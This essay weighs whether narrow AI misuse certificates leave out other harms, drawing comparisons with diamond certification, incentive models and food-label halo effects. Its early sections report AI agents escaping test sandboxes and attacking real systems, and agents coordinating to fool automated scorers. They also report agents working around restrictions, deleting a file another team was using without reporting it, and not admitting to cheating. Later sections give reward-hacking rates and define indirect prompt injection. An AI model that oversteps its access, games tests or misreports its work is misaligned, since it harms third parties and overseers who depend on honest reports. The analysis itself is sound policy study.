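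In principle, a certifier could test for both harms by giving a model conversations with people in distress and pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's age. These tests would need no laboratory or secret material, so cost is a poor reason to leave them out. A better reason is that governments might not agree on the right answers, just as the diamond scheme's members have failed to agree on state violence.

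### A cyberattack with no malicious user

In July 2026 OpenAI was running its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) through a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the agents escaped their offline test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a bulletin board to find ways to fool the test's automatic scorer.

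It was a real cyberattack on a real company, but a certificate for cyber misuse would not have covered it, because nobody had used the agents to do harm.

That month Anthropic disclosed similar incidents, in which its Mythos 5 and an internal research model gained unauthorised access to real systems during testing. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet (Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026)). In a later assessment, Anthropic edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the systems were real, and Mythos 5 still attacked them. The company called these actions misaligned but narrow. The models were always trying to solve the assigned exercise and never hid what they had done. Anthropic thought such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

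The company's next report makes that reassurance less convincing. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published on 9 October 2026, describes actions that Claude took on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Some of these actions took place during the company's everyday use of the model. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police marked the tip as spam, but they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

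Whether a cyber certificate would help with any of this depends on what the certifier measured. A model that passed because it was bad at hacking would also be less able to hack by accident, so the certificate would give some protection beyond the misuse it covered. There would be no such protection if the model passed because filters blocked malicious requests. The agents in ExploitGym were working on a legitimate exercise, so there was no malicious request to block.

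### From 0.8% to 62.8%

Outsiders have begun to measure this kind of conduct. On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures reward hacking, which means passing a task's automatic check without properly doing the task. It has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a file another team was still using and did not report it.

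OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, as InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) also reports. The margins of error are wide enough to make close rankings meaningless, but they cannot explain the difference between the best and worst models. For Claude Opus 5.5, also at 4.1%, the range is 1.2% to 7.8%.

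If models that resisted misuse also behaved well, a misuse certificate would be a rough guide to conduct after all. Gray Swan's front page gives three recent models scores for both:

| Model | Chance that one attempt breaks the biological safeguards | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The models rank in the same order in both columns, which slightly supports the case for narrow certificates. But three models from two companies are far too few to establish a pattern, and Faisal reports that the ranking reverses on a test of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. Google's newest models are among the best at resisting this attack. A buyer therefore cannot assume that a model that scores well on one kind of safety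 will score well on another.

Earlier British tests had worse results. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the AI Security Institute tried five leading models on cyber tasks and all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked. The finding that all five cheated is compatible with Gray Swan's low rates, because it counts a model as cheating even if it cheats only once in a hundred runs.

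How often an agent cheats also depends on the agents around it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When Vaid told the agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Even after an AI reviewer rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated.

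This complicates the critics' case. It shows that the omitted harm is real and can spread, but that a certifier would struggle to measure it. A model that cheats in 2% of runs when working alone might cheat in half of them when working in a team, and the certifier cannot test every team a customer might build.

There is little good evidence of how often agents misbehave in ordinary work. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public user complaints, including 622 about destructive actions such as deleting files. It rates 121 of them as severe, meaning irreversible or critical. The complaints are unverified, an AI model sorted them, and nobody counted the tasks that went well, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

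### Grading the developers' policies

The people who would shape an AI misuse certificate have already written something like a first draft of its scope in their frontier safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) graded all twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, research they did at SaferAI, which studies how AI companies manage risk.

The researchers used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. These cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them (with safeguards, for example) and governing the whole process. On each criterion, a company could score from 0%, if its framework did not mention the matter, to 100%. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "may consider". One researcher initially scored three of the areas and another scored governance. Two more then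 checked every score for consistency, and the team published its reasons for all 780 scores.

| Company | Overall | Identifying risks | Treating risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 41% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 38% |
| G42 | 24% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 20% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 27% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 28% |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% | 23% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 5% |
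| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 12% | 8% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 8% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% |

The median overall score is 18%. A company that matched its best peer on each criterion would score 51%, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low marks.

All twelve companies scored between 0% and 10% on finding previously unknown risks, the result that matters most for scope. A company could have earned marks by promising open-ended red teaming, in which testers probe a model without deciding beforehand what to look for. Amazon and G42 acknowledge that testing may turn up new risks, and NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks", but none of the companies commits to a process for discovering new kinds of risk. Most watch two to four areas they chose in advance, such as biological weapons and hacking.

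Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for explaining why they left other risks out. Cohere did give a reason for excluding nuclear risks and models that copy themselves, saying that research on them is still immature. That is an odd reason to exclude them, since research on a new danger would probably also be immature.

A certificate for one misuse would have the same gap by design, because the certifier decides what to look for before testing begins. Moonshot's models became good at hacking without anyone trying to teach them, and a certifier who tested only for biological misuse would have had no reason to check for it. The certifier could add some open-ended testing and publish whatever it found without grading it pass or fail. The EU's safety chapter already calls for open-ended testing as part of its evaluations.

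These marks are for documents, and a company may do more than it promises. Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in 2022 but got no credit for it because it was not in the framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed. They admit that their standard is aspirational, and one of them helped write that standard. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third. The near-zero marks for finding unknown risks are less open to dispute than the overall ranking, because anyone can check that something is missing from all twelve texts.

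The study also suggests another explanation for the Grok episode. xAI scored 5% for treating risks, the lowest of the twelve companies. It had dropped specific thresholds that appeared in a draft of its framework, and it released Grok 4 without the report on test results that it had promised in the framework. A company this lax about the dangers it had promised to manage might well have been lax about sexualised images too, regardless of what it had signed.

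### Who gets left out

Governments negotiated the definition of a conflict diamond, which covers rebels but exempts governments. A misuse certificate would similarly cover malicious users but exempt developers, who would have a large say in its scope because they own the models and know the most about them.

The suspicion is stronger because an AI company would be promising something it already wants, like a government certifying that no rebels profited from diamonds. A test for flattery, or for designs that manipulate people into staying online, could count against features that make money. Gray Swan tests for both, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0% for sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily) and 30.7% for manipulative designs, where lower is better.

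The meaning of "misuse" is also open to dispute. A certificate would treat misuse as a harm that the developer has to guard against. But in answering the Raine family's lawsuit, OpenAI used the word to shift responsibility from itself to a boy who had died. It argued that Adam Raine's death was caused at least partly by his own "misuse" of ChatGPT, in violation of its terms of use. Whoever writes a certificate would need to prevent developers from shifting responsibility to users in this way.

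The comparison has limits. Zimbabwe's army knew it was shooting miners, and its government profited. Anthropic gained nothing when Claude sent the police a false tip, and it has commercial reasons to prevent another. Leaving false tips out of a misuse certificate would look more like neglect than self-protection.

Developers also sometimes report on harm from their own products. Anthropic (2025) published a pilot report with the opposite scope, which covers harmful actions by its models and sets aside cases where people's intentional misuse plays a central role. But the report is limited to actions that could contribute significantly to a catastrophe, and it excludes flattery and cheating on tests. An agent that fakes its results would therefore fall outside both documents, since the misuse certificate requires a malicious person and the pilot report requires a possible catastrophe.

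It does seem to matter who writes the rules. Thirteen independent experts drafted the EU's code, with comments from developers and others. Every signatory must assess four risks, which are not limited to malicious users and include loss of control of the model. This is only one case, but it suggests that a misuse certificate need not leave out the system's own conduct if somebody other than the developers decides what it covers.

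### "No certificate covers everything"

Defenders can reply that every certificate leaves something out. An inspector who certifies a lift does not check the building's fire doors, and nobody objects as long as someone else checks them. On this view, an omission is harmful only if nothing else covers what was left out.

The reply is sound, but it makes the case for a narrow certificate depend on other protections, whose quality varies. Britain has had codes of practice for online services in force since March 2025, with specific measures against child sexual abuse material and fraud (UK government). In December 2025 the government added serious self-harm to the list of more than 130 offences that services must act against most actively, according to Computer Weekly. After the Grok images spread, the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January 2026, and the European Commission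 opened one on 26 January under its law on online platforms. So other protections did cover this harm, but they took effect after people had made and shared the pictures. The British codes are also written for search engines and services that connect users, and a chatbot that someone talks to alone may be neither.

The Raine and Mobley cases have reached court under laws not written for AI. The families and applicants have to show what went wrong inside a product they cannot inspect, but they have someone to sue.

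Existing law covers the system's own conduct least. Computer crime laws usually require that a person meant to break in, and in the ExploitGym attack no person did. California's SB 53 and the EU's safety chapter address loss of control, but they are aimed at disasters, and a false tip to the police is far less serious. Most of what the public knows about such behaviour comes from disclosures by developers and findings by testers such as Gray Swan, and no law obliges anyone to act on them. By the defenders' own standard, then, leaving an agent's unprompted break-ins out of a certificate is much harder to defend than leaving out discrimination, which does limited harm because a rejected applicant can go to court.

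## Does work on one harm take attention and effort from others?

Leaving a harm out of a certificate does little damage if other people keep working on that harm. Critics of the diamond scheme and critics of AI safety research both fear that this work will stop. The public might stop worrying about the omitted harms, an organisation might move its staff and money elsewhere, or a government might decide that it no longer needs a law. Researchers have tested some of these fears much better than others.

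### Extinction headlines and everyday harms

Critics charged most loudly in 2023 that AI safety research takes attention and effort from other harms. That May, leading AI researchers and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, complained that a "fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" was hijacking attention. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, said that putting hypothetical dangers first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about a future doomsday "when AI poses risks today".

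Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on the public. Between February and June 2024, they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, and another about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. To keep the style consistent, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to read like those in the *New York Times*.

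Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened. They rated only capability in the first experiment, likelihood and importance in the second, and all three in the third.

As expected, the extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If people had a fixed amount of concern, their ratings of immediate harms should have fallen.

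| Judgement about immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
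| Impact if they happen | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happen | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value measures how likely chance alone is to produce an effect that large, and it is adjusted for the many hypotheses tested. Six of the seven effects are increases, but only the first is clearly more than chance.

The exception, and the result that best supports the distraction claim, is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level. The third experiment was larger and did not replicate it. Judging from that experiment's unadjusted figures, the true effect there probably lies between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4, so a fall of 0.42 is unlikely among Americans. But half of the participants in the second experiment were British and the third included none, so an effect among British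 people remains possible.

Participants could also rate both dangers nine out of ten, while a minister who spends money on one danger has less for the other. They answered soon after reading five headlines, so the experiments are weak evidence about the effects of years of news coverage. And a reassuring certificate could affect people's other worries differently than alarming headlines do.

The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the experiments as evidence against the idea that one harm simply distracts individuals from others. It leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

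Extinction may also compete poorly for the public's attention. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk communication for public mobilization* tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and found that messages about existential risk mobilised people least, in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children were the most effective.

### Searches, followers and grants in 2023

Older, weaker evidence from people's behavior outside these experiments points the same way. After the extinction warnings of spring 2023, people generally searched Google for prominent critics of AI's present harms, including Buolamwini and Whittaker, about as often as before or more often. Such critics also gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before.

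The search data contain one possible case of crowding out. From January 2022 until late 2023, when searches about AI extinction rose by one standard deviation (a measure of their usual variation), searches about AI and copyright tended to fall by 0.3 standard deviations, after allowing for general interest in AI. But searches for the Algorithmic Justice League tended to rise by the same amount, and most other topics showed no clear change. Some other event could have affected two kinds of search at once, so none of these links is good evidence that one caused the other.

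Grants to organisations working on present harms also did not fall. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, nearly four times as much per year. The MacArthur Foundation raised its two-year grant to another such group, AI for the People, from $200,000 to $350,000. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for this kind of work.

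These grants make a sudden collapse in funding unlikely, but they can't show whether money was being diverted more gradually. Foundations often plan grants months ahead, so some of these may have been decided before the warnings. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 had also drawn interest to almost everything connected with AI. The Algorithmic Justice League could have received more than before and still less than it would have if nobody had talked about extinction.

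### Attention runs out sooner than worry

The distraction claim rests on an idea psychologists call the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, which holds that people have limited emotional resources, so a new fear pushes out an old one. Researchers could test this during the Covid-19 pandemic, which gave almost everyone a new fear at once.

*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) tracked attention and worry in six metropolitan areas in the United States, Italy and China. As attention to Covid rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, and found little sign that their concern about the climate had fallen. But British people tweeted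 less about climate change, according to The Psychologist's account of the team's analysis of about 124 million tweets.

*Climate Anxiety in Perspective* calls the evidence on worry mixed and cites research in which worry about the climate fell during armed conflicts. Still, the pandemic studies suggest that people can stay concerned about a problem while giving it less of their time. Hoes and Gilardi's ratings are closer to a measure of concern than of time spent, so they may have tested the one that is less likely to fall.

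Disaster victims can lose aid when another event takes the news coverage. In May 1999 a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people on the same day that a student shot six classmates at a school near Atlanta. American television networks covered the shooting and ignored the storm, and the US government sent the storm's victims no relief. A year earlier, on a quieter news day, the networks had covered an Indian storm of similar size. The American ambassador declared that storm a disaster two days later, which released aid.

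Eisensee and Strömberg, in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, looked for the same pattern in 5,212 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. Worse disasters attract both more news coverage and more aid, so to isolate the effect of coverage they used the Olympics and other big stories, which take up airtime but are unrelated to how badly a disaster's victims need help. Duck of Minerva's *The Olympics Make You Care Less About Milwaukee*, a summary of their results, reports that a disaster was 5% less likely to receive relief during the Olympics. On the busiest news days, a disaster needed six times as many casualties to have the same chance of relief as one on the quietest days.

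Donors seem to make similar trade-offs. Yildirim, Simonov and colleagues (2020), in *Are Political and Charitable Giving Substitutes?*, found that foreign natural disasters lead people to give more to charity and less to politicians.

This is good evidence that attention to one thing can take help away from another, but the Olympics and floods are unrelated, and two harms from the same technology may compete less. A newspaper that hires a reporter to cover AI and biological weapons will probably also get stories about AI and fraud from that reporter. An evening news broadcast also has a fixed length, so its stories compete unusually directly. A legislature's calendar, or the working week of the few people who know how to test a model, might be limited in a similar way.

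### Rewarding one of two tasks

A standard economic account of effort inside organisations, Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), starts from a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not measure. Paying for a measured task rewards work, but it also affects how people divide their attention among their duties.

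A certificate does much the same for a company that makes AI models. Suppose the company puts effort x into the certified harm and effort y into all others. It gains one unit from each unit of either kind of work, perhaps because it avoids lawsuits or because its staff care. The certificate adds a reward, c, for each unit of x. A small version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, which leaves out luck and the worker's dislike of risk, gives the company this payoff:

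(1 + c)x + y − ½(x² + y² + 2gxy)

The part after the minus sign is the cost of the work, which rises faster as effort grows. The number g measures how much the two kinds of work compete. It is positive if work on one raises the cost of the other, as when both need the same few testers, and negative if it lowers that cost, as when both use the same tools.

The company adds effort of each kind until the last unit costs as much as it brings in:

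1 + c = x + gy

1 = y + gx

Solving the two equations gives the effort it puts into each:

x = (1 + c − g) ÷ (1 − g²)

y = (1 − g(1 + c)) ÷ (1 − g²)

The table shows what happens when a certificate raises c from 0 to 0.5.

| How the two kinds of work interact | Effort on the certified harm | Effort on other harms |
|---|---|---|
| They compete (g = 0.5) | 0.67 → 1.33 | 0.67 → 0.33 |
| They are independent (g = 0) | 1.00 → 1.50 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
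| They share tools (g = −0.25) | 1.33 → 1.87 | 1.33 → 1.47 |

When the two compete, the certificate halves the work on other harms. Yet the company's total effort rises from 1.33 to 1.67, so it could truthfully say it was doing more safety work than before. If the reward rose to c = 1, the company would stop working on the other harms.

Holmstrom and Milgrom build much of their argument on the extreme case, in which both tasks draw on the same supply of attention and a unit of it is equally hard for the worker to give to either (g = 1 in the formula). If the measured task earns any reward, the worker then puts no effort into the other. They show that an employer who needs both tasks done may do best to pay a fixed wage, even if it can measure one perfectly. By the same reasoning, having no certificate could be better than having a narrow one.

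But their model also supports the opposite conclusion when the tasks help each other. The more that work on the measured task makes the other task easier, the stronger the case for rewarding work on the measured task. Whether a narrow certificate does harm therefore depends heavily on g.

### Which case fits an AI safety team?

Nobody outside the companies can calculate g. That would take figures on how many people and how much money a developer assigns to each harm, before and after the developer is rewarded for working on one of them. No leading developer appears to publish these figures.

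The answer probably differs between resources. Software tools are the most likely to have a negative g. Once engineers have built a filter that catches requests about pathogens, they can adapt parts of it to catch requests for scam letters, and a test system that monitors an agent during a hacking task can also record whether the agent cheats. For specialist staff, g is closer to zero, since a virologist who stops testing for biological misuse can't help much with age discrimination in hiring.

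Work on different harms is more likely to compete for money and for time before a release date. An eight-week laboratory trial like Hong's could use up money that would have paid for many thousands of simulated conversations with people in distress. A certificate might therefore take little from work on other harms if it relied on computer tests, but a good deal if it required a new laboratory trial for every major release.

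At some jewellery companies, work on human rights has evidently competed with more urgent demands. Human Rights Watch reported in 2020 that companies that had been investing in responsible sourcing "diverted attention and resources" to managing the Covid crisis. But the pandemic also closed their shops and cut their sales, which a certificate would not do, so this example probably overstates the effect of an ordinary change in priorities.

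*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the competition can begin earlier, with the definition of the field. If people come to see AI safety as preventing future catastrophes, research on present harms automatically becomes a lower priority, and politicians stop consulting the people who know about those harms. Researchers who study present AI systems would have to justify their work by showing that it also reduces the chance of a catastrophe. The argument is plausible, but it describes what would follow from a definition that many people in the field do not accept.

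A recent survey gives little sign that one AI risk dominates experts' concerns. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three risks, out of 24, that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8% of the experts chose them. Random choices would have given each risk about 12.5%. Concentrated power, disinformation and the loss of a shared sense of reality all came within about five percentage points of the top risk. The survey measured opinions, and budgets could be far more lopsided because funders and employers decide what experts work on.

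Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest splitting competing tasks into separate jobs. One worker would do the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong rewards for performance, and another would do the rest. An AI company could give its work on uncertified harms to a separate team, with a manager whose bonus does not depend on the certificate. This would stop staff from neglecting one task for the other. It would do less to stop the executive who sets both teams' budgets from favoring work on the certified harm, since the certificate rewards the company as a whole.

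Governments face a similar choice with their own testers. A ministry could keep some staff working on other harms by putting them in a separate institute, but Britain has only one, the AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until 2025).

### Do voluntary schemes weaken support for law?

The strongest experimental evidence of crowding out concerns regulation. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) suspected that companies adopt modest limits on themselves to avoid stricter government regulation. They tested this on voters, environmental activists and government officials.

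They first asked people how much they supported strict environmental rules, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. They then described a voluntary scheme and asked again. Versions of the scheme differed in whether companies promised packaging with 70% or 30% recycled content, and whether all or only half of the companies in the industry joined. Even fairly modest schemes reduced support for strict laws in all three groups, and the effect was strongest when every company took part.

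Malhotra (2019) simulates political fights over regulation. The side that wanted regulation dominated in 68% of cases when companies did nothing, 4% when every company joined a demanding scheme, and 16% when every company joined an undemanding one. The undemanding scheme therefore gave companies about four-fifths of the political benefit of the demanding one. Because these percentages come from simulations, they are a poor guide to how often a real legislature would drop a bill.

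A single-harm AI certificate that every leading developer accepted would look a lot like the broad, undemanding scheme. Developers would have another reason to join, since the certificate might spare them stricter rules. The danger would be smaller if only a few companies joined.

But the experiments compare a voluntary scheme with a law on the same problem. A company that recycles more of its packaging gives people some reason to think a ban on packaging is less necessary, but much less reason to oppose a law on factory wages. Likewise, an AI certificate for biological misuse might weaken support for a law on that misuse without changing support for a law on hiring software. Researchers could test this by describing such a certificate to half of a group of officials and then asking them all whether they support the hiring law. Nobody appears to have done this.

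Replacing a law with a voluntary scheme is not always a loss. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* cites research suggesting that self-regulation can have lower transaction costs than public regulation, although the benefits may be smaller and depend on companies making a genuine effort. This argument applies only to the harm that the scheme covers. If a biological misuse certificate did stop a law against discriminatory software, no voluntary scheme would be addressing discrimination in that law's place.

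Recent AI policy contains examples on both sides. In October 2023, a few months after the extinction warnings, President Biden issued an executive order that dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic dangers. Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In a single session in 2025, California's legislature passed its catastrophe law, Senate Bill 53, and a law requiring companion chatbot operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

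Britain's AI Safety Summit, in November 2023, fits the critics' account better. Three of its four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to extreme dangers, and the fourth covered threats to democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle bias and misinformation. Defenders of the Kimberley Process give the same reason for leaving labour and human rights to others.

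Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who once made the distraction argument, has since said that he was wrong. He distinguishes between distracting individuals, which Hoes and Gilardi tested, and distracting the campaigning groups that influence policy. He thinks the second has not happened either. In his view, groups worried about catastrophes and groups worried about present harms have often benefited from each other's efforts, even though they are generally unwilling to work together. This is an informed opinion, but it is still one observer's reading of events.

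### What came after the Kimberley Process

The Kimberley Process has not stopped all wider work on the diamond trade. Several broader initiatives have followed in the more than twenty years since it began, although IPIS alleges that it crowds out such work.

| Year | Initiative | Covers diamonds? |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Responsible Jewellery Council, an industry body with its own certificate | Yes |
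| 2010 | Dodd-Frank Act, which requires listed American companies to report on four minerals | No |
| 2011 | OECD guidance on due diligence for minerals | Yes |
| 2017 | EU regulation on conflict minerals, which sets due diligence duties for importers | No |
| 2019 | Responsible Jewellery Council's revised standard, in line with the OECD guidance | Yes |
| 2021 | System of Warranties declaration that refers to human and labour rights | Yes |

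Human Rights Watch also lists a new standard from the Initiative for Responsible Mining Assurance, which it calls robust, and projects that trace stones with digital ledgers and lasers. It is less impressed by some of the other initiatives. About 30% of the Responsible Jewellery Council's members, for example, benefited from the reputation of membership without having completed its certification. These initiatives show that the Kimberley Process did not stop all wider work, though many of them may be weak.

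The jewellers themselves also seem to have done more. In its 2020 assessment, Human Rights Watch found that 11 of 15 companies had improved. Eight of the 15 had taken steps to trace more of their gold or diamonds, and ten disclosed more about their checks. Four still told the public almost nothing, and none of the 15 published its audit reports.

The Kimberley certificate could still be taking attention and effort from other harms despite that improvement. The certificate was the same in 2018 and 2020, so it cannot explain why companies changed. They may have responded to customers, governments or Human Rights Watch's unflattering 2018 ranking.

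The longer sequence since 2003 has the same weakness, because every date in the table is consistent with two different accounts of what would have happened without the Kimberley Process. Public anger about conflict diamonds was high around 2000, and governments might have used it to pass a broad due diligence law for diamonds within a few years, in which case the scheme crowded out a valuable law. Or the anger might have faded after the wars in Angola and Sierra Leone ended in 2002. The scheme would then have helped the wider cause, because its meetings gave campaigners an occasion to publish their evidence about Marange.

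A comparison with gold is more useful, because the same jewellers buy both and gold has no Kimberley certificate. If the certificate had replaced jewellers' own checks, they should be better at tracing gold than diamonds. Human Rights Watch found that most of them could trace neither to the mine. This is only weak evidence that the certificate did not replace their checks, because gold is harder to trace than diamonds, since refiners melt together gold from many mines. Without the certificate, jewellers might have traced diamonds much better than gold.

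The laws suggest the opposite. The American and European laws cover the same four minerals, including gold, and both leave out diamonds. Lawmakers may have left diamonds out because they thought the Kimberley Process had already dealt with them, which would be the kind of crowding out that IPIS describes. But armed groups in eastern Congo were making money from those four minerals, and that was reason enough to choose them. Records of the debates would be better evidence than the dates. If legislators cited the Kimberley certificate as their reason for leaving diamonds out, the critics would have the proof they have so far lacked.

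A law can also explicitly exempt certificate holders from a duty. In 2020 Human Rights Watch warned that several jurisdictions were planning or debating supply chain laws that would automatically spare companies some obligations or penalties if they belonged to an industry scheme. It named the Responsible Jewellery Council and the London Bullion Market Association, a gold traders' body, as examples. Those schemes at least require companies to report on their human rights checks. If a law gave the same exemption to holders of a single-harm certificate, a company could escape its duties on child labour by showing that its diamonds had not funded a rebellion.

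## Do people read more into a certificate than it tests?

A law that excused certificate holders from unrelated duties would treat passing one test as evidence of good conduct in general. Shoppers may draw the same conclusion. Its reliability depends largely on how many products the certifier rejects.

### What a buyer can learn from one test

Suppose a certifier examines 1,000 items, of which 50 have harm A and 200 have harm B. The two harms are independent, so 10 items have both and 760 (76%) have neither. The certifier looks only for harm A and rejects 45 of the 50 items that have it.

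The certificate works well for harm A. Only five of the 955 items that pass have that harm, so a buyer's risk falls from 5% to about 0.5%. The risk of harm B stays at 20%, because nine of the rejected items had it and 191 of the 955 that pass do too. All 760 clean items pass, and they now make up 79.6% of the certified items.

A buyer who takes the certificate as general clearance thinks the only bad items left are the five the certifier missed, and so believes that 99.5% are clean, which is 20 percentage points too high.

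Harms often occur together. For example, a trader who buys from rebels may not ask whether children did the digging. But even complete overlap helps very little. If all 50 items with harm A also had harm B, 800 items would be clean from the start, and rejecting 45 of the others would raise the clean share from 80% to only about 84%.

The reason is that a certifier cannot make a bad item good. It can only take items out of the pool, which leaves the same number of clean items in a smaller total. As long as it never rejects a clean item:

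clean share afterwards = clean share before ÷ (1 − share rejected)

The certifier here rejects 4.5% of the items, so certification raises the share of items free of the other harm by less than 5% of its original value, no matter how strongly the two harms are correlated. A test that rejected half the items could be far more informative about other harms.

A buyer can learn little about other abuses from a Kimberley Process certificate, and less as conflict diamonds become rarer. If conflict diamonds are now under 1% of the trade, as the scheme's defenders say, removing all of them would raise the share of stones free of forced labour by at most about 1% of its current value, for example from 80% to 80.8%.

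A voluntary AI certificate is harder to judge, because developers would decide whether to apply. Careful companies might be more eager to apply, which would make the certificate a rough sign of general care. But a company with a poor reputation has more to gain from a seal. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) cites research in which websites with one organisation's seal were generally less trustworthy than those without it.

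### Organic cookies and fair-trade chocolate

Research on food labels provides the clearest evidence that people credit a product with qualities nobody has certified. Psychologists call this a halo effect. Schuldt and Schwarz (2010), in *The “organic” path to obesity?*, showed 114 University of Michigan students the nutrition label for Oreo cookies and told 72 of them that the cookies contained organic flour and sugar. Everyone's label listed 160 calories for two cookies, and the instructions drew attention to that figure.

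The students then rated the cookies' calories relative to other brands, from 1 (fewer) to 7 (more). The average was 3.94 for the organic cookies and 5.17 for the ordinary ones, a gap of almost one standard deviation, which is large for an experiment of this kind. The students also thought it was fine to eat the organic cookies more often than the ordinary ones.

In a second experiment, 214 students read about a dieter who was thinking of skipping her evening run. They were a little more willing to excuse her if she had chosen an organic dessert than if she had chosen an ordinary one (5.42 against 4.99 out of 7). The effect was much smaller than in the first experiment and only just reached statistical significance.

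Besson, Lalot and colleagues (2019), in *The calories underestimation of “organic” food*, repeated the cookie experiment with 151 psychology students and then with 269 members of the general public. Together, the two samples gave extremely strong evidence for the effect. The researchers had expected people's automatic associations with the word "organic" to explain the effect, but those associations did not.

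Many people see both organic food and low-calorie food as healthy, so it is fairly easy to infer one from the other. A farmer's pay has nothing to do with calories, which makes fair trade a better comparison with a diamond or AI certificate. In *The “Fair Trade” Effect*, Schuldt and colleagues report that people judged chocolate to be lower in calories when it was described as fair trade. The evidence here is weaker, since one of the experiments had only 56 participants, recruited online for a nickel each, according to Big Think. In another, only people with strong ethical views about food thought chocolate had fewer calories if its maker treated workers well.

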